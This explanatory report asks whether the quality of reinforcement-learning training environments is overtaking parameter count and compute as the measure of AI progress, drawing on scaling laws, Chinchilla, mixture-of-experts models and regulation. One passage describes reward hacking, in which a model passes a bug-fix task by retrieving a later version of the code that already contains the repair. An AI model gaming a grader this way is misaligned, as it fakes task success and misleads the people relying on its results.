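# Whether training environment quality is replacing model size as the main measure of AI progress

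## What it means to measure AI progress

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by a model's size, the computation and data used to train it, and its test scores. For years, size was the most familiar of these measures. Since 2025, some researchers and companies have argued that the quality of training environments, the simulated workplaces and graded tasks in which models learn by trial and error, now matters more. Whether it can replace size as the main measure of progress depends partly on evidence and partly on what "main measure" means.

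### How a model learns

A language model contains a very large number of parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model's size is its total number of parameters. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers also report the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token.

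Training sets the values of the parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm corrects the parameters after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train it.

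Post-training is all training after pretraining. Part of it is imitation, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well.

RL requires an environment in which the model can act. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI. They define a training environment by the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task pairs an instruction to reach a goal in the environment with a grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt. Many papers call the grader a verifier.

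For example, a model might be asked to fix a calendar program that skips 29 February. The environment is a copy of the program's code repository (the folder that holds a project and its history) from before the bug was fixed, on a computer with the usual programming tools. The task is the instruction to fix the bug, and the grader is a set of automated tests. Some tests fail on the faulty code and must pass after the repair. Others already pass and must keep passing, so that the model can't fix the bug by breaking another part of the program that the tests cover. The model opens files, edits the code, may run the program, and stops. The grader then runs the tests and returns a score, such as 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

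Training uses many rollouts, or attempts, of the same task. If 6 out of 64 succeed, the algorithm changes the parameters to make what the model did in those 6 more likely. If all 64 fail or all succeed, the common algorithms can't use the task to improve the model, because they work by comparing one attempt with another.

A high score does not always mean that the model repaired the calendar. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may look up later versions of the repository, which already contain the repair. The tests pass, the grader returns a 1, and training reinforces looking up the answer. Getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

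Training environments vary widely in how much of the world they imitate. Many mathematics problems need only a question and an answer key. Other tasks run inside copies of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes builders who connect several such copies, so that a message on a simulated Slack, the office chat program, can change the request while the model is halfway through a coding task.

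### Inputs, outcomes and capability

Input measures track what went into a model, such as parameters, tokens of training data, training compute, the number of environments a laboratory has bought and the money it paid for them. Outcome measures test what the finished model can do. The most common is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number.

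Neither a model's scale nor its benchmark score is the same as its capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capability. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which scale influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and the scores include measurement error. The concern is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Psychologists developed formal ways to assess it for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a practical form of the problem in AI, an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

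An environment such as the calendar task is an input when a laboratory trains a model on it and an outcome measure when the laboratory only tests a model on it. Most demand is for training. Barber and Denain report that an employee of one environment start-up put requests for training environments at perhaps 10 to 20 times those for benchmarks. But because the same environment can serve both purposes, a claim about what models now learn from is easily mistaken for a claim about how far they have come.

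### Three meanings of "main measure"

Someone who calls environment quality the main measure of progress may mean that it is the main cause of progress, the best predictor of what a model can do, or the number that laboratories, investors and governments watch. Any of these can be true without the others.

Data quality, for example, contributes to AI progress but is a poor measure of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it crucial to a model's capabilities but note that it lacks objective or standardised methods of measurement. Conversely, a measure can be useful without being a cause of progress. A model's score on a law exam may predict its score on a medical exam quite well, although taking the law exam did not improve its abilities.

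Some of the numbers people watch have legal force. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's September 2025 law on the most advanced models (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA copy) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler note that an annex to the EU's act also lists parameter count among the criteria for identifying risky models, along with the quantity and quality of training data.

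A measure can stay in official use after it becomes a weaker indicator of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Regulators adopted it early, and then RL and the computation a model uses while answering both grew in relative importance. California's threshold partly addresses this by also counting the compute that developers spend on RL, but it counts a FLOP spent on a badly built task the same as any other.

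Investors and laboratories have put money into environments. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a start-up that builds simulated jobs for AI agents. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare that figure with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. They judge that spending on compute far exceeds spending on environments, even allowing for OpenAI's larger size. These sums are fair evidence of what buyers believe causes progress, but much weaker evidence of quality, because poor environments cost money too.

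### Four tests for a measure

A measure of AI progress must be a number that people can observe, compare between models and use to predict capability, and it must be hard to inflate. Heim and Koessler used similar requirements when they asked which number regulators should use to select models for closer scrutiny. Some of those requirements are now in California law. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, how early a developer can tell whether they cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that they do.

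Observation is the most basic of the four. Anyone can count a model's parameters if its developer has released them, but Barber and Denain found that the market for environments remains largely hidden from the public.

Counts of training environments are hard to compare because, unlike training compute, they have no common unit. Some people use "environment" to mean a single task in its own container, and others use it to mean a collection of many tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment usually holds one. Two laboratories that each report a thousand environments may therefore have trained on very different numbers of tasks.

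The EU's legislators wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 111* that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't run benchmarks until there is a model to test.

How easy a number is to distort depends on who is using it. Heim and Koessler were mostly concerned with developers who want to seem less capable to escape regulation, but developers seeking investment have reason to seem more capable. Parameter counts can mislead in both directions. Developers can trim parameters from a finished model without necessarily losing capability, and designs that use only part of the model at a time can raise the total without a matching gain in capability. A count of environments seems even easier to inflate. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain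 of "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them hastily generated website copies that do not work properly.

Heim and Koessler rated a range of candidates. Four of them bear on the comparison with environments:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
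| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |

These are first-pass judgements from 2024 about risk, for which capability is only a proxy, but they show a useful trade-off. Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about but are the easiest of the four candidates to game, while training compute is easy to check but less informative. Environment quality is not among the candidates. The closest one is training data, and the part of it that people can count is the amount.

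### The thesis and its source

*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, July 2025) argues, in the words of one of its headings, that "good RL environments are the bottleneck". According to the essay, earlier models learned the basics from cheap data, such as images labelled and short texts written in bulk by low-paid contractors. Current models have the basics but struggle with long pieces of work, such as managing a large software project. To learn such work, a model has to practise in software that imitates the job, and specialists have to build that software, working full-time for months. For example, an environment that trains a model to work as an infrastructure engineer would have to test whether the systems the model builds stay up when parts fail, resist attack and cope with growth, not merely whether they run once under controlled conditions.

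In their historical argument, Besiroglu and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero, a Google program for the board game Go, with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. AlphaGo Zero took more compute to train, but it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce code. They attribute the difference mainly to training data, which was Go games for AlphaGo Zero and natural language for GPT-3. They expect laboratories to learn a similar lesson if they enlarge their models without improving the environments to match.

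The contrast between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero shows that compute alone does not determine what a system can do. It is weaker evidence for the importance of environments. GPT-3 learned from text and had no environment, while AlphaGo Zero learned by RL in an environment that graded it without error, because the rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero was limited by having only one kind of task. If the example generalizes, "quality" has to include which tasks an environment contains as well as how reliably it grades them.

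The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that says it "builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs", and it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This commercial interest does not make the thesis false, and people who build environments are well placed to see what effect the environments have. But the essay contains examples and reasoning but no experiments, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

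The bottleneck claim is also narrower than people sometimes assume. A bottleneck is a cause, the input whose shortage holds back the rest. Besiroglu and colleagues do not propose a score for environment quality or suggest tracking progress by one.

### The argument in four premises

To get from "environments are the bottleneck" to "environment quality is replacing size as the main measure", one needs something like the following:

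1. Size no longer tracks capability.
2. Recent gains come from environments.
3. Environment quality can be measured.
4. Environment quality predicts capability better than the alternatives do.

The sections that follow test these premises. Each is less simple than it looks.

The claim that size no longer tracks capability could mean that larger models have stopped being better, or only that differences in size explain little of the difference between today's leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends some support to the second reading. It reports that since January 2025 improvements had increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used "rather than from increasing model size alone", and that developers continued to train larger models.

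The same finding leaves open whether environments caused the gains. Compute used when the model runs is a separate cause. Within post-training, a gain may come from better environments, more environments, or more compute used on the same ones. Barber and Denain describe labs that widened the range of tasks and raised RL compute together, starting with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on math and coding problems with checkable answers. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that holds one of them constant.

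Environment quality is how much useful capability a set of environments and tasks produces for a given model and compute budget. The direct way to measure it is to train a model on the set and test it afterwards, but the result is itself an outcome measure, so it would almost inevitably agree with capability. The fourth premise is meaningful only if someone can judge quality before training, from features of the environments such as the reliability of their graders. Quality also depends on the model. A model that solves the calendar task 6 times in 64 may learn a lot from it, while one that solves it every time learns nothing, so the same environment can be good for one laboratory and useless to another.

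The premises also support different claims. If environments were the main cause of recent gains, Besiroglu and colleagues would be right about the bottleneck even if nobody could score environment quality. The claim that quality is the best predictor also requires the third and fourth premises. For quality to become the number people watch, someone only has to publish a score that investors or regulators adopt, whether or not it predicts anything.

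## Model size

The claim that size no longer tracks capability assumes that it once did, and in 2020 there was good reason to think so. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. For models with more than enough data, they found that

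L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant. The exponent is small, so the gains are slow. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16%. But the trend held across more than six orders of magnitude, and the model's shape, such as how many layers it had, made little difference.

The curves for data and compute were just as smooth. Size became the headline number because of another result, about how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data only as compute to the power 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a model over five times larger on less than twice as much text. They wrote that extra compute "should be spent primarily on larger models". If everyone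 followed that advice, a parameter count would be a fair summary of a training run, because the amounts of data and compute could be inferred from it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 came out the same year and was more than 100 times larger than the largest model in those experiments. Its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Because they were trained on the same amount of data, size was the obvious explanation for the differences between them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described GPT-3 as "the largest known dense language model" (a dense model uses all its parameters for every token) and showed average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rising with parameter count. At a workshop recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021),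 participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

Developers then built larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Gopher was trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG on slightly fewer.

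### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revisited how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and analysed the results in three ways. The easiest to follow compares models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute levels. A larger model uses more compute per token, so at a given level it trains on fewer tokens. At each level, final loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, with higher loss for models that were too small or had trained on too little text. The lowest point of the curve marks the best size for that amount of compute.

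In one analysis, the best model size and the best amount of training data grew with compute at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. The other two analyses gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. It normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, so measurements taken partway through came from models whose learning rate was still too high. This made training on less data look worse than it was and biased the estimated trend towards larger models. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship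 bends slightly at larger scales.

Extrapolating the new curves to Gopher's compute gives a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The two training runs used about the same amount of compute, since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
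|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, 5 examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also did better than Megatron-Turing, which was more than seven times its size, on most of the tests that Hoffmann and colleagues report for both.

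Hoffmann and colleagues point out most of the experiment's limits. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm and split text into tokens slightly differently. Because it was trained on four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. These limits are unlikely to explain gains of seven to eleven points across such different tests.

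Model size still mattered after Chinchilla. In the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, loss falls as parameters increase, provided that the amount of data increases with them. But Chinchilla made parameter counts less informative, because once laboratories could choose very different ratios of data to parameters, a model's size no longer indicated how much training it had received.

### Why serving users made models smaller

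Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a dense model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on one. Serving a model has therefore used as much compute as training it once users have put through three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for Chinchilla is about 4.2 trillion. A laboratory that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, because the cheaper answers make up for the less efficient training.

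Demand of that kind arrived with ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that this demand was one of the main reasons model sizes fell after March 2023. Erdil, who later co-wrote the essay that called environments the bottleneck, gives the example of Meta, which raised training compute between Llama 2 and Llama 3 but kept the model at 70 billion parameters. Laboratories also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which made the cost and speed of each token matter more.

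OpenAI had stopped publishing model sizes by then. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that GPT-4 was the company's first model without a disclosed parameter count. The often quoted figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from an unconfirmed report. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end.

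Erdil estimated the undisclosed sizes of GPT-4's successors from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Using a model of what it costs to run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, but warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Erdil guessed about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15. Open models are firmer evidence because their sizes are disclosed. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4.

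Scientific American took a more dramatic comparison from a later edition of the AI Index, one that overstates how much models shrank. In that comparison, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. But Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is still very large, at about 18-fold in two years rather than 140-fold.

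### Total and active parameters

Most of the largest models of 2026 are mixtures of experts, in which much of each layer is split into many blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to a few of them. In Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the router picks 16 of 896 experts. The rest are not used for that token but may be used for the next one.

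The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters, which the hardware must hold in memory, or by its active parameters, which largely determine the computation per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That makes it 40 times the size of Chinchilla by total parameters, but only about one and a half times the size by active parameters.

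Developers can raise a model's total parameter count without changing its active count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is ambiguous when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per total parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, but over 670 per active parameter. Chinchilla's rule came from dense models, so neither figure is a clean test of it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense model of one trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be worth training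 at that size. V4 Pro's pretraining took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual approximation from active parameters and tokens. A trillion parameters therefore no longer implies as large a training run as it would have in 2022.

The number of active parameters is not a reliable guide to how much computation it takes to run a model either. V4 Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek V3.2. But with a million tokens of context, it needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, because DeepSeek redesigned attention, the part of the model that uses information from earlier text.

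Sources also disagree about which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because their curves were cleaner without them. The same choice now affects far more parameters. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 125 billion parameters "plus" a lookup table of another 51 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as 1.6 trillion in the preview version and 1.7 trillion in the August release. These differences are much smaller than the one between total and active parameters, but they affect even models whose developers have disclosed everything.

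### What size predicts

Model size seems most useful as a predictor of how many facts a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Some ask for the year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one real piece of work. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters did (R² = 0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, since each one adds storage even when it is idle for most tokens.

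Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, reached a similar result using a different method. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 dense models, size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 74 to 94% within single model families. This difference suggests that much of the variation size leaves unexplained comes from how developers train their models.

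Reasoning depends on size in a different way. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) repeated the valley experiment at nine levels of compute, but looked for the best size separately for knowledge questions and for code, which it used as a stand-in for reasoning. For a given amount of compute, knowledge did best with more parameters, and code did best with more data. Changing how much of each kind of text the models read moved the best sizes, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when each made up the same share of the training text. The study covered only one kind of reasoning, used small models with at most 8 billion parameters, and measured how well they predicted correct answers rather than whether they could solve problems.

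Li's results over time support the same conclusion. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on common benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, scores on Li's questions would have risen by 0.0129 a month for models of the same size. The measured rise was 0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently hasn't let them remember many more obscure facts.

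DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth of V4 Pro's total, but was trained on nearly as many tokens. DeepSeek reports that Flash does worse on tests of knowledge "due to its smaller parameter scale" but achieves comparable results on reasoning when it can use more tokens for reasoning. On agent tasks, which require acting over many steps, Flash matches Pro on several benchmarks but falls behind on the hardest ones.

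That last result suggests that size does more than store facts. Long, difficult agent tasks are what builders of environments want to train, and the larger model kept an advantage on them after DeepSeek had put both models through the same kind of post-training. The comparison can't show why, since Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters and so does more computation on every token.

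Size is also an imprecise predictor among the largest models. Li's correlation is so high partly because the models differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000. When the method is used to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Kimi K3 is less than twice the size of V4 Pro, so Li's test could not reliably show which is larger.

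### The record from 2020 to 2026

The table below separates sizes that developers have published from those that outsiders have estimated or that rest on reports and announcements.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | Disclosed |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 2021 | 1.7 trillion | a fraction | Disclosed |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | all | Disclosed |
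| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | all | Disclosed |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | unknown | Rumoured |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | Disclosed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | unknown | Estimated by Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | unknown | Estimated by Erdil |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
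| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok V9-Medium | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | unknown | Announced by xAI |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 5 | unreleased | 6 or 10 trillion | unknown | Statements by Elon Musk |

The market research firm Omdia concluded in spring 2026 that frontier models had almost stopped growing. According to the Cyprus Mail, Omdia found that their parameter counts had risen by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell attributed much of the change to agents, which get more of their performance from using tools and less from the model itself.

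A growth rate like that depends heavily on the starting point. The largest disclosed total parameter count rose by roughly 10% a year from the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, to Kimi K3, but by almost 60% a year from GPT-3 to Kimi K3. The higher rate includes the effect of changing from a dense design to a mixture of experts, whereas the lower rate compares two models that both use a mixture of experts. Neither rate includes closed models, which are what most people mean by the frontier.

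Open models are clearly growing again. Moonshot AI's previous generation had one trillion parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025). With K3, the total nearly tripled within a year, and the number of active parameters more than tripled. The company still advertises size. Its announcement on the Kimi (2026) website calls K3 the first open model in the three-trillion class and says Kimi models were the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. The Beijing government also emphasized the model's size in its headline, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

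The same announcement concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. This is poor evidence against the importance of size, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of those models, which may well be larger. Li estimates that several closed models plausibly have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model in the study, though with the same threefold margin of error.

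A model's price no longer helps much in estimating its size. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, the same price Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Erdil estimated that it had 400 billion parameters. Because of sparser designs, newer chips and different profit margins, two models can sell for the same price even when one has seven times as many total parameters.

The largest figures for closed models come from Musk. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recounts that in November 2025 he put Grok 5 at six trillion parameters, double the size of the base model for Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he mentioned models of six and ten trillion parameters in training. In June, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI's new 1.5-trillion-parameter model was about three times the size of the one in production, which is hard to reconcile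 with a three-trillion-parameter Grok 4. By December 2026 Grok 5 had still not been released. Musk had conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, did not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he expected Grok 5 to do so.

In December 2024, Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4, but nobody outside the closed laboratories can check that forecast.

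### Whether size still tracks capability

DeepSeek's model card, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lets readers compare models of different sizes within one generation and across two. Its scores are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
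| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MultiLoKo (local knowledge in many languages) | 38.7 | 42.2 | 51.1 |

Within the V4 generation, the larger model scores higher on every row, by the widest margin on local knowledge. Across generations, V4 Flash outscores V3.2 with less than half the parameters, even on knowledge. Li's finding that facts don't compress may still be right on average, since a gap of that size is within the method's margin of error, but there are clearly exceptions.

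The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Larger models are still better, and developers who can afford them keep building them, but parameter counts can no longer be used to rank models from different developers or different years. Size is a poor guide to how good a model is unless its data, design and date are also known, and the parameter counts of the leading closed models are not public.

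This supports the case for environments less than it seems to. V4 Flash overtook V3.2 before either had any post-training, so environments can't explain that result. Chinchilla weakened the link between size and capability in 2022 using only more training text, and the cost of serving users weakened it further. Parameter count had stopped being the main measure of progress at least two years before anyone at Mechanize argued that environments were the bottleneck.

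## Training compute and training data

Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of text it learned from into one number, so it avoids the ambiguity that Chinchilla exposed in parameter counts. Epoch AI bases its forecasts on training compute.

### How to count operations

The estimate of two operations per parameter to process a token, and six to train on one, follows from how a model does its arithmetic. It multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In training, the algorithm then has to work backwards from the error. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to this kind of accounting, puts this backward pass at four operations per parameter. Half of them trace the error back to the inputs of each layer, and the other half work out how to correct the parameters. For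 a model with N active parameters and D training tokens, the two passes together take

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. For Chinchilla, that is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

D includes repeats, so a text that the model reads twice counts twice. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues count repeats by multiplying the number of training examples by the number of passes through them. The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones. The compute for this part grows with the square of the text's length. The omission is small when texts are short compared with 12 times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token), but it matters for models that train on very long documents.

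The table applies the formula to four pretraining runs whose size and data the developers disclosed.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

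V4 Pro has the fewest active parameters of the four, but DeepSeek used 16 times as much compute to train it as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Many leading developers disclose neither number. For their models, Sevilla and colleagues offer a second method, which multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice (utilization). Epoch AI gives the example of iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chips. With a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 45% utilization instead would raise the estimate by 50%.

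### Why compute suits forecasters

A laboratory can choose a different parameter count for each model, but compute depends on chips, electricity and money, which all leave evidence before a model exists. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each future year from spending on its computer cluster, computing speed per dollar and the run's length. If past trends continued, the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year and its cluster would cost about $200 billion by 2030.

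Forecasters can also check such projections against physical limits. Epoch's researchers found that all the training runs implied by an early version would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so they lowered their assumptions about investment.

Outsiders can also use electricity capacity to estimate how much compute a secretive company has. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and reaches a broadly similar estimate from reports of what OpenAI paid for cloud computing. This total covers everything the company does, including serving users, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

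The same data suggest that growth might slow once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimates that together they used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As a simplified illustration, if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would need about 80% of the total within five years. Their growth would then depend on how fast the whole industry can add compute, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

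A forecast of compute is useful only if compute affects capability. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also lists data and better algorithms as crucial. The Kaplan and Hoffmann curves support this for one training method at a time, since loss fell predictably as each team used more compute. They are much less useful for comparing two laboratories that train in different ways.

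### Epoch AI's record

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models going back to 1950. It counts 1,102 of them as notable, for example because they set a new state of the art or had many users. In December 2026, Our World in Data used this database to report that the compute used to train notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times as much as Chinchilla and 3,000 times as much as GPT-3.

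About half of the notable models have no training compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence from that list doesn't show whether it trains with less compute, because models without an estimate can't appear there.

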